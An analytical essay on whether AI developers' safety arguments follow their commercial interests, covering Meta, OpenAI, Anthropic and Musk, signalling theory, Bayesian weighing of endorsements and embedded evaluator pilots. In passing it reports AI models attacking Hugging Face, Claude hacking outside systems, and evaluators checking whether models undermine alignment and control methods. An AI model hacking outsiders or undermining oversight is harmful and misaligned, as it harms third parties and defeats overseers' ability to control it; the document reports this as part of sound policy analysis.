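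*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026), a study of OpenAI's vocabulary, is harder to interpret. It covers 424 articles on the company's website and 180 publications, from December 2015 to July 2025. "Ethics" or a related word appeared in 16 of the articles (3.8%) and 31 of the publications (17%). Mentions of safety on the website rose from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a narrower language of safety and alignment, which attracts technical staff and investors but leaves out questions of justice. They call this ethics-washing, the use of ethical language to protect a reputation without accepting real constraints.

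The charge is odd because OpenAI hardly used the word, although Wilfley and colleagues presumably mean that its talk of safety served the same purpose. The yearly totals also aren't adjusted for how much OpenAI published, so many words would have become more frequent as the company grew. Word counts can also mislead when a word has more than one meaning. "Policy" was most common on the website in 2017, when it usually meant the rule by which a trained system chooses its actions. Because the study covers only one company, its results can't distinguish commercial motives for using safety language from the effect of having more dangerous models to discuss.

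### The comparison with drug trials

Medicine has much better evidence on how financial interests relate to research findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would, so most of the favourable results would have appeared without the sponsor's money.

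The usual signs of poor research did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were as good as others on most standard checks, and better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who was receiving which treatment, but their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

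More recently, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials that companies paid for entirely (92%) and in 85 of the 106 that they paid for in part (80%). Bias doesn't fully explain these high rates, because companies mostly run large trials of drugs that have already done well in smaller ones, and doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a drug that works.

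AI developers might be biased in a similar way. A developer could run a safety test carefully and still get a flattering result by choosing which danger to test for, or by describing an ambiguous result too favourably. But nobody can apply the figure of 1.27 to AI. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that the medical comparison is possible because most trials declare who funded them and many are similar enough to combine. Researchers can compare thousands of sponsored trials with thousands of others, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and all have a commercial interest. A trial also measures whether patients recovered, while an argument about superintelligence predicts something that has not happened yet.

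### Following one organisation over time

When there is no comparison group, the best substitute is to compare an organisation with its earlier self. The relevant dates are when its technical or commercial position changed, when its safety argument changed and when new evidence about the danger appeared.

| Case | Change in position | Change in argument | New evidence about the danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
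| Meta on open weights | April to June 2025: a disappointing model, then an expensive new laboratory | July 2025: more caution about what to release | May to July 2025: competitors add safeguards against biological misuse |
| OpenAI on open weights | January 2025: a strong free competitor from DeepSeek | January 2025: Altman wants a new approach to open source | August 2025: OpenAI publishes tests of its own open-weight model |
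| Anthropic on stopping alone | 2023 to 2026: growth from a small challenger into a leading company | February 2026: it drops its promise | Stronger models, which made the danger greater |
| Anthropic on slowing down together | By 2026: a place at or near the front | September 2026: Amodei proposes pacing | Summer 2026: faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face |
| Musk on a pause | March 2023: he incorporates xAI | July 2023: he calls a pause unrealistic | Nothing that made a pause less necessary |

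### Meta's case for openness and its later caution

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open models should be safer than closed ones because many more people can examine them. He also explained why openness suited Meta. The company did not sell access to models, so giving them away cost it little revenue, and he did not want it to depend on a competitor's closed technology as its apps depend on Apple's phones.

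Meta's situation had changed by July 2025. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers in April. In June it set up a new superintelligence laboratory, offered researchers very large pay packages and invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI. On 30 July Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The same day he told investors that Meta was considering whether sharing its largest models would mainly help competitors.

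The danger had arguably changed too. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI took a similar step in July. Zuckerberg had also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta had not promised to release everything and would hold a model back if its abilities made release irresponsible. Meta's safety framework, published in February 2025, included the same exception. But when Zuckerberg became more cautious in July 2025, he did not identify any dangerous ability in a Meta model.

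Strategic talk and motivated reasoning both remain possible explanations. Zuckerberg gave investors a commercial reason for holding back models while giving the public a safety reason, and he may well have believed both. Selection cannot explain his change of emphasis, because he wrote both essays, although the new laboratory's leaders may have influenced him. Reverse causation doesn't fit, because Meta was an advertising company long before it had a theory about open models.

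In July 2026, Meta signed the open-weights letter while keeping its strong Muse Spark model closed. This let it benefit from other companies' open models without giving competitors its best work. But a company would also do this if it sincerely thought that most models were safe to release and a few were not. To tell self-interest from sincere belief, outsiders would need to know which abilities made Muse Spark too dangerous to publish.

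### OpenAI's two changes of mind about openness

OpenAI became less open in stages. Sutskever's 2016 email shows that its leaders already expected to share less as they got closer to AGI. When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020 without releasing the weights, it gave three reasons: sales would pay for its research, most people could not afford to run such a large model, and OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily if it controlled access. In March 2023 it withheld the technical details of GPT-4 because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for the time being, though he expected safety to become more important.

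Commercial interest played a part, as OpenAI itself said. But the company did not invent the safety argument to protect its revenue, because Sutskever had made a version of it before OpenAI had any. Reverse causation, in which safety views shape a developer's position, therefore remains a partial explanation, alongside the strategic use of safety arguments.

The second change was much faster. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model. Eleven days later Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that a new strategy was not the highest priority. In August OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2.

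Nobody had learned in those eleven days that open weights were safer than they had seemed. The speed of the change suggests strategic talk, or at least commercial pressure. But the change could also have a sound safety rationale, because a developer achieves less by withholding its weights when a competitor gives its own away. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, releasing another adds little danger. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of the larger model to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. This was real evidence about the danger, but it came after Altman had said he wanted to change course. OpenAI also kept its strongest models closed, so it gave up little by adopting the new argument.

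### The reported retreat from chip controls

OpenAI's apparent change of view on export controls shows the risk of building a theory on one news report. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*, reported on 20 October that OpenAI had stopped pushing for controls on chips for China. The information came from congressional aides and lobbyists who had spoken to Politico.

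OpenAI had possible commercial motives for its lobbying. It depends on Nvidia for chips, and Nvidia wants to sell to China. OpenAI also had Chinese customers of its own. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in July that both companies confirmed supplying advanced AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. But these motives are not evidence that OpenAI acted on them, and neither report connects these sales with its lobbying.

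Just over three weeks later, on 13 November, Seyfferth (2026) reported in *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China*, a German article citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was backing an effort in Congress to restrict China's access to AI chips. The company had either returned to supporting restrictions or never stopped. Its lobbyists may have gone quiet for tactical reasons, or the October report may have embarrassed the company into speaking up. The aides could also have mistaken a pause in lobbying for a change of policy.

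The public record therefore suggests a period of reported silence followed by renewed support, but not a lasting retreat. This case can't be used to test any of the explanations for a match, because the argument may not have changed.

### Anthropic's promise to stop and its proposal to slow down

In July 2023, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told a Senate committee that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. Yet he opposed an American pause. In a passage that Abiri quotes, he said that by pausing, the United States would only "hand over its power" to adversaries with different values.

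Two months later Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels, inspired by the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, and to pause training if its models were advancing faster than those safeguards. The promise did not depend on what other companies did. The policy interfered little with the business at the time, and Anthropic assured customers that it would "not alter current uses of Claude".

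In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause unilaterally. The new version of the policy separated what the company would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. Kaplan told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while its competitors went ahead. According to Time, Anthropic still said it would delay development if it thought that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular reports on the risks of its models.

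Keeping the promise had become far more expensive by then. Anthropic had raised $30 billion that same month, and a long pause would have let its rivals take its customers. Its models had also become more dangerous, so the evidence about danger alone made the promise more important. But the prospect that others would follow had worsened, since neither governments nor most competitors had adopted similar commitments. That is a legitimate reason to reconsider the promise, though it was supposed to hold even if nobody else stopped.

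Motivated reasoning fits this history well. A company that expects a rule to be easy to follow may adopt it sincerely, then find the arguments against it more persuasive once it becomes a burden. Anthropic's leaders may instead have made the promise strategically, never expecting to keep it, but no public document shows this. The promise may also have been a departure from the company's usual position, to which the later policy returned. Amodei had argued before the committee in 2023 that stopping would hand power to worse actors, and Kaplan gave much the same reason for dropping the promise.

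Seven months after removing it, Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down. He wanted extra time now but not in 2023 because, he argued, the earlier models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. This reasoning is convenient for Anthropic, since a pause in 2023 would have kept the company behind OpenAI, while a coordinated slowdown in 2026 would keep it at or near the front.

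Amodei's argument also has support independent of Anthropic's rank, since models in 2026 attacked real computer systems in ways that earlier ones could not. And the argument is less of a reversal than it looks, because Anthropic's 2023 statement of strategy already implied that researchers would learn less from weaker models. Anthropic's rank and the evidence changed in the same period, so the timing cannot show which one changed Amodei's position. Selection cannot be the main explanation, because he led the company throughout.

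### Musk and the 2023 pause letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it. Company records in Nevada later showed that he had incorporated xAI on 9 March, thirteen days before the letter. In July, when he introduced the company publicly, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could but did not think a pause was realistic.

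A six-month pause would barely have slowed xAI, which had no model to train further and needed months to hire people and buy chips. It did not present its first chatbot, Grok, until November 2023. OpenAI would have had to pause its training while a new competitor caught up. It is therefore plausible that Elon Musk had a strategic motive for calling for the pause, and his signature on the open letter is poor evidence that he was sincere.

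Musk had also been warning about AI since at least 2014, long before he had a company that could gain from a pause. He may have signed the letter because he was worried, and founded xAI because he did not expect the letter to work and trusted himself more than OpenAI. In that case, his commercial interest followed from his safety views. Altman used similar reasoning when he proposed OpenAI to Musk in 2015, and in both cases the reasoning could also be self-serving.

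### Arguments that stayed the same

Some people have kept their argument when it became less convenient. Musk told American state governors in 2017 that the government should regulate AI before a disaster happened, and in 2024 he supported SB 1047, which would have applied to his own company. His continued support for regulation is evidence against the claim that safety arguments follow interests, but he had given up on a pause, which is evidence for it.

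Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, defended open models while Meta was openly releasing its best ones. He kept defending them after the company became more cautious, and he left in late 2025 to found a start-up. This fits the selection explanation, in which individuals keep their views and a company's position shifts as people come and go. The evidence is weaker because his new company also favours open research, which gives him a new interest in defending openness.

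Demis Hassabis still hoped for an international scientific effort to complete AGI after Google stopped holding back its chatbot and began racing OpenAI. But he would support a pause only if everyone joined, so he did not have to act on that hope. An argument that stays the same when the speaker's interests change is weak evidence against the influence of those interests if the speaker does not have to act on it.

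Nvidia's long opposition to chip controls tells outsiders even less, since its interest in selling chips to China has not changed either.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Counting these cases would overstate how often safety arguments follow interests, because the cases are well known for their striking reversals. Suppose that 100 companies' interests changed and 20 of the companies then changed their safety arguments to match. If journalists wrote about 15 of those 20, and about only 4 of the 80 companies that kept their arguments, a reader would know of 19 cases. The argument would have followed the interest in 15 of them, or 79%, although the true rate was 20%.

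There are also far too few cases to generalize from. Even if three of four randomly chosen companies had changed their arguments to suit their interests, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 19% to 99%.

Critics can also make the claim seem true by deciding what counts as an interest after they know a company's position. Meta gains from open models because they weaken its competitors, and from closed ones because they protect its investment. A critic who chooses the interest after reading Zuckerberg's essay will therefore always find one that matches its argument.

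A systematic test would have to set the companies, measures and predictions in advance. Researchers could list every developer above a certain size and record each year how much of its revenue came from selling access to models, how its models ranked and whether it sold chips or cloud computing. Before reading a company's statements, they would write down which policies each change in these measures should make more attractive to it. Other people who did not know which company had made each statement could then score the statements on fixed questions, such as how freely developers should release model weights.

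The test would also need companies that saw the same new evidence but whose interests did not change. Support for releasing weights could be scored from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning full support. Over two years, the average score might fall from 8 to 5 among companies that have started to sell access to models. Among other companies it might fall from 8 to 7, presumably because models have become more dangerous. The change in business model would then account for about two points of the first group's three-point fall. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without the change in business model, which is doubtful when each frontier developer is unusual in its own way.

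Timing could also distort the result. A company that plans to sell access next year may change its safety argument now, making the argument appear to come before the interest. Internal planning documents would show which came first, but outsiders rarely see them. The best examples so far, OpenAI's early emails, became public only because Musk and OpenAI fell out.

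## What costly actions reveal about a developer's motives

A company can publish a safety argument while giving up almost nothing, so the argument alone reveals little about its motives. A sacrifice made for safety may reveal more. The economist Michael Spence explained why in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), a paper on how employers can identify able workers when every applicant claims to be one.

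In a simple version of his model, able workers are worth 2 to an employer and other workers are worth 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least E units of education and 1 to everyone else. The effort of getting that education is equivalent to losing E in pay for less able workers and E/2 for able workers. Since the education raises pay by 1, less able workers get it only if E is less than 1, and able workers get it only if E is less than 2. If E is between 1 and 2, only able workers get the education, so it identifies them even if it taught them nothing useful.

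### When a sacrifice is informative

Suppose a safety measure would earn any AI developer $2 billion through a better reputation, and a sincere developer also values the added safety at $3 billion. An insincere developer will pay up to $2 billion for the measure, and a sincere one up to $5 billion.

| Cost of the measure | Insincere developer's net gain | Sincere developer's net gain | Who acts |
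| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | Both |
| $4 billion | −$2 billion | $1 billion | Only the sincere one |
| $6 billion | −$4 billion | −$1 billion | Neither |

Suppose a sincere developer would pay up to $5 billion for a safety measure, and an insincere one would pay up to $2 billion. Outsiders can tell them apart only when the measure costs between $2 billion and $5 billion. Both would refuse to pay $6 billion, so a developer that refuses may still be sincere.

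In practice, outsiders have to guess these figures. Suppose they think a developer is as likely to be sincere as not, and that there is a 30% chance the improved reputation is worth more than a $4 billion cost. A sincere developer would act either way, while an insincere one would have a 30% chance of acting. If the developer acts, their estimate of the probability that it is sincere rises from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 77%.

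A reputation for safety is worth more to a company when the public is alarmed, Congress is considering a law, or the company is about to sell shares. All three applied to Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, so the sacrifices it made then reveal less about its motives than the same sacrifices would have in a quieter year.

### What Calvin and Amodei counted

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, publicly questioned what kind of company Anthropic was, following the leak of a draft bill it had shared with Congress. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Calvin's nine criticisms of the company and summarises Amodei's reply.

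| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's reply |
| --- | --- |
| An in-house team designing chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that began before his call for pacing |
| A Responsible Scaling Policy that no longer promises to stop unilaterally; a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal use of models | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
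| A letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders; the comment "you can't do safety from second place"; a draft bill that would override much state law | Anthropic could have handled these better |

Amodei answered with his own list of choices that had helped safety but hurt Anthropic commercially. The company had worked for SB 53, California's transparency law, when regulation was unpopular. It had filtered biology requests aggressively, delayed its Mythos model, published *Policy on the AI Exponential* and clashed with the Pentagon. It had also supported export controls, refused to sell to China-based companies, published long reports on its models' risks and contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He said such choices "far outweigh" the ones Calvin had listed.

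One action that required a large sacrifice may reveal more about a developer's motives than nine that required little, so counting entries can't settle the question. Four of Amodei's examples show how much the sacrifices vary.

| Choice | Likely cost | Can Anthropic reverse it? | Who pays | Other possible reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering biology requests | Some lost sales and extra computing | Easily | Anthropic, and biologists whose legitimate requests fail | Avoiding lawsuits and scandal |
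| Clash with the Pentagon | A contract worth up to $200 million, and perhaps other business | With difficulty | Shareholders | Keeping staff who would object |
| Refusing customers based in China | Their revenue, for as long as the refusal lasts | Easily | Shareholders and the refused customers | Making distillation harder, pleasing Washington |
| Contributing 5% of its stock | $50 billion if the company is worth $1 trillion | Not once the fund owns the shares | Shareholders | Goodwill before the public share sale |

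The gift of stock is by far the largest sacrifice, but it is weak evidence that the company cares about safety in particular, since a company might give shares away to become more popular. Giving away 5% of the shares would pay for itself if the goodwill raised the company's value by about 5.3%, because the remaining 95% would then be worth as much as the whole company was before.

The clash with the Pentagon is better evidence, because Anthropic could have dropped its limits on military use and had no guarantee that customers would approve if it kept them. Its refusal to sell to Chinese companies also cost it business that OpenAI and Google accepted through those companies' Singapore units. But refusing helps protect Anthropic's models from copying, so a company interested only in profit might also have refused. Even an expensive choice reveals little about motives if it was forced. Mowshowitz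 doesn't think any of Amodei's choices were schemes, but he suspects that circumstances the public couldn't see forced several of them.

Calvin's items need the same scrutiny. An action is evidence against a company's sincerity only if a sincere company would have been less likely than an insincere one to take it. The $500 billion in computing deals is therefore weak evidence of why Anthropic wants to lead. A company that cared only about profit would sign them, and so would one that believed it had to be at the frontier to make AI safer. The deals will affect what Anthropic wants later, because a company with such large bills needs fast-growing revenue and will find it harder to slow down.

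The draft bill is more revealing, because a company earns no public goodwill from a proposal it makes in private. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, the bill it was based on. He wasn't sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override. Anthropic had said in June that it could accept such an override in exchange for a strong federal law, so the leak did not expose a secret reversal. A month after the leak, however, Amodei asked for a federal law that would mostly let states set stricter rules. Either the criticism persuaded him or it made his earlier position too unpopular to keep.

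In its letter to Congress, Anthropic called the hacking incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test. That wording protected the company's reputation with the people who might regulate it. Anthropic later withdrew the claim, which was embarrassing but did it little harm. The letter doesn't settle whether Anthropic was sincere, because the company could have written it to mislead Congress or because its staff wanted to believe it. It mainly shows that outsiders should check Anthropic's accounts of its own accidents.

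Anthropic deserves little credit for its promise to stop, because the promise required no sacrifice at first and the company abandoned it after it began to require one.

### Two interruptions in training

In June 2026 Anthropic was proposing a coordinated slowdown across the AI industry but had not started one itself. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the proposal was genuine. "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead," he said of Amodei in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

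In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei said the company wanted to improve alignment and the protection of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be almost half its lead.

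Lifland and his colleagues at AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so they can use what they learn to improve the model once training starts. By comparison, Lifland expects that the 14-day wait before using new models for research would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress.

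The estimate also affects how much the delay shows about Anthropic's sincerity. If the company loses only a few days of progress relative to its rivals, the main cost is the profit lost by releasing its next product late. Suppose the new model would add $1 billion a month to profits. Selling it six weeks late would cost about $1.4 billion, less than the $2 billion that a good reputation was worth in the example above, so an insincere company would accept the delay too. The true figures could be much higher or lower. Anthropic also published the decision together with its proposals for legislation, when a reputation for restraint was especially useful.

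A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and be using its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay that Amodei had announced so publicly. Outside evaluators could settle the matter by comparing the company's training schedule before and after the decision. What Anthropic does in January will also be informative, because it will give up more if it waits until its security work is done than if it resumes on time with the work unfinished.

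Altman said that an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A developer would have to investigate such an attack even if it cared only about lawsuits, so the pause is weaker evidence of sincerity than a delay that no accident prompted. The pause could still have done more for safety than such a delay if engineers used it to fix what had gone wrong.

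Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and said that companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent such incidents. Setting rules in advance would also make a company's motives easier to judge, because it could no longer pause only when pausing required little sacrifice.

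### Sacrifices by Google, Meta and Moonshot

Google's closest equivalent to Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon came in 2018, when it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. It also promised not to develop AI for weapons. Thousands of employees had protested against the contract, so Google may have been trying to keep its staff. The lost revenue was tiny for Google. In February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons from its principles.

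METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study in which Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Meta risked an embarrassing finding, but the assessment covered only a month. Refusing would also have looked bad because Meta's main rivals were taking part, so its participation is weaker evidence of its motives than if it had volunteered alone.

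The comparable case among open-weight developers is Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Moonshot cannot recall the weights it has released, but it can train its next model on the material. Moonshot had little revenue at stake and political reasons to be careful, so an insincere developer in its position could have made the same choice.

### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

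In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman soon made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Both companies also joined a looser White House accord, described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Once several companies have made the same promise, the terms each one grants evaluators are better evidence of its motives than the promise itself.

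Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI chose four organisations, each with a narrower task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo staff will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them aligned or under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

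| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests |
| Publication | Results of its risk assessments | Two reports | One report, with no results from models used only inside OpenAI |
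| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information |
| Openness about limits | METR can say whether redactions affected its findings | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI refused |

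OpenAI's other two assessors are METR, which will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the help but thinks this arrangement resembles contract work.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees can tell evaluators what they have overlooked. If someone OpenAI hasn't already approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before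 having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It may have narrowed the access to protect its secrets, or because Altman had promised more than the company was willing to give. Either way, the September pledge required very little of OpenAI, and the pilots are a better measure of how much scrutiny it will accept. Mowshowitz still credits OpenAI for starting the pilots voluntarily.

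Anthropic has granted more and has already had to accept some unwelcome results. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. A company that only wanted a favourable report would not have given an evaluator the chance to publish that. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had heavily redacted the companion study, so readers know they are relying on METR's judgement there and can't check it.

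In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR's staff know they can lose their access if they displease Anthropic. METR reported having about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It takes no cash from those companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost it a lot of money. Gyges would have preferred a contract that gave a professional auditor powers Anthropic couldn't revoke.

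He wrote in September, before Anthropic had announced the detailed terms, and METR's published disagreement is some evidence that it isn't just trying to please Anthropic. Removing METR would also be conspicuous now that Anthropic has publicized the arrangement. But evaluators who fear losing access may soften a finding or avoid a question, and outsiders would never know. The arrangement is most likely to fail if Anthropic develops something it badly wants to hide, which is also when it matters most. Letting evaluators in can therefore be good evidence of what a company wants now, but it is a weak check on what the company does later.

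### Whether companies kept their promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, such as to test models, protect model weights and report risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each of the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, they searched for evidence that the company met each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

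The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reason to keep their security measures secret. Some signatories barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Meta scored zero on weight security, but it was publicly releasing the weights of its best models at the time. A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed a company's behavior either, because Wang and colleagues could not tell what the companies would have done without them.

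The White House created no penalty for breaking the commitments and no system for checking them, so signing carried little risk for any company, and both sincere and insincere companies had reason to do it. Wang and colleagues recommend precise promises that the public can verify, for example through a report six months later on what each company has done. Empty promises would then be riskier to make, and keeping a promise would be better evidence of sincerity.

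### Why a sincere developer can still be wrong

Costly actions expose strategic talk better than they expose motivated reasoning, because people may make large sacrifices for a convenient belief they sincerely hold. If Anthropic's leaders have persuaded themselves that the world is safer with their company in the lead, they might give up the Pentagon's business and $50 billion in stock and still be wrong about that.

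A developer's strategy depends on facts that costly actions cannot reveal. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's decision to stay in the race by supposing that things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if someone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first, staying in the race raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to 70%, so it should stay.

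But Anthropic's presence may also make everyone hurry. If that lowers both figures by 15 percentage points, to 65% and 45%, the overall chance with Anthropic in the race falls to 55%, and the world would be better off if it left. A sincere company could believe either set of numbers. Outsiders can't choose between them without knowing how much Anthropic speeds up its competitors and how much safer its own models are, and they couldn't learn either of those things from seeing the company give away all its profits.

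## How an outsider can test an interested party's argument

When Anthropic asks for mandatory testing, an official can examine the argument and also ask how much weight to give Anthropic's support for it. That support matters only for the parts of the argument the official can't check, because a claim's origin doesn't make it false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives a rough idea of how much it should count.

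### How far an endorsement should move a listener

Suppose a listener thinks a proposed policy is as likely to be good as bad. A company that would profit from the policy then endorses it. The listener guesses that the company would do so 90% of the time if the policy were good and 80% of the time if it were bad, since it makes money either way. Bayes' rule divides the chance of a good policy with an endorsement by the total chance of an endorsement:

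0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%

The listener has learned almost nothing from the endorsement. Now suppose the policy would cost the company money, so that it would endorse the policy 30% of the time if it were good and only 5% of the time if it were bad. The same calculation now puts the chance that the policy is good at 0.15 / 0.175, or about 86%. How much the listener learns depends on the ratio between the two chances of endorsement, which is 9 to 8 for the convenient policy and 6 to 1 for the costly one.

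A refusal to endorse is evidence too, and the pattern reverses.

| Policy | Endorsed if good | Endorsed if bad | Belief after endorsement | Belief after refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profitable for the company | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Costly for the company | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |

An outsider should become noticeably more doubtful about a policy when a company rejects it even though it would make the company money, as when Amodei rejected a ban on Chinese open-weight models. A company's rejection of a policy that would hurt it is much weaker evidence, because most companies would reject such a policy whether it was good or bad.

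Several endorsements that suit the speakers' interests can add up, but only if the speakers reached their views separately. Ten independent endorsements, each enough on its own to raise belief from 50% to 53%, would together raise it to about 76%. Endorsements from ten companies that share an interest and a trade association might together deserve little more weight than one.

All of these percentages are guesses about the speaker. A listener who already dislikes a company can choose numbers that make its statements worthless as evidence, so it helps to write them down before hearing what the company has to say. A company may also endorse a costly policy to improve its reputation. If it would do so 20% of the time when the policy is bad, its endorsement raises the listener's belief that the policy is good to only 60%.

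### Six checks on the argument

Since a convenient endorsement is worth so little, most of the work lies in examining the argument and the remedy. Six checks cover the ways in which an interest is most likely to distort them:

1. State the argument without its author.
2. Ask whether it would persuade if a rival made it.
3. Look for support from people with different interests.
4. Check whether the remedy goes further than the risk requires.
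5. Look for a remedy that would serve the same aim at the proponent's expense.
6. Ask what evidence would change the proponent's mind.

Restating an argument without its author's name stops admiration or dislike from substituting for missing reasoning. It also shows which premises rest on trust. "Nobody can recall released weights" is equally true whether Anthropic or Nvidia says it, but "Our tests found this model safe" is much less convincing without a name. It would be a mistake to discard premises that rest on trust altogether, because a company that has often published embarrassing results deserves more belief about its private tests than one that never has. A hostile listener can weaken an argument while restating it, so the restated version should be one that its author would accept.

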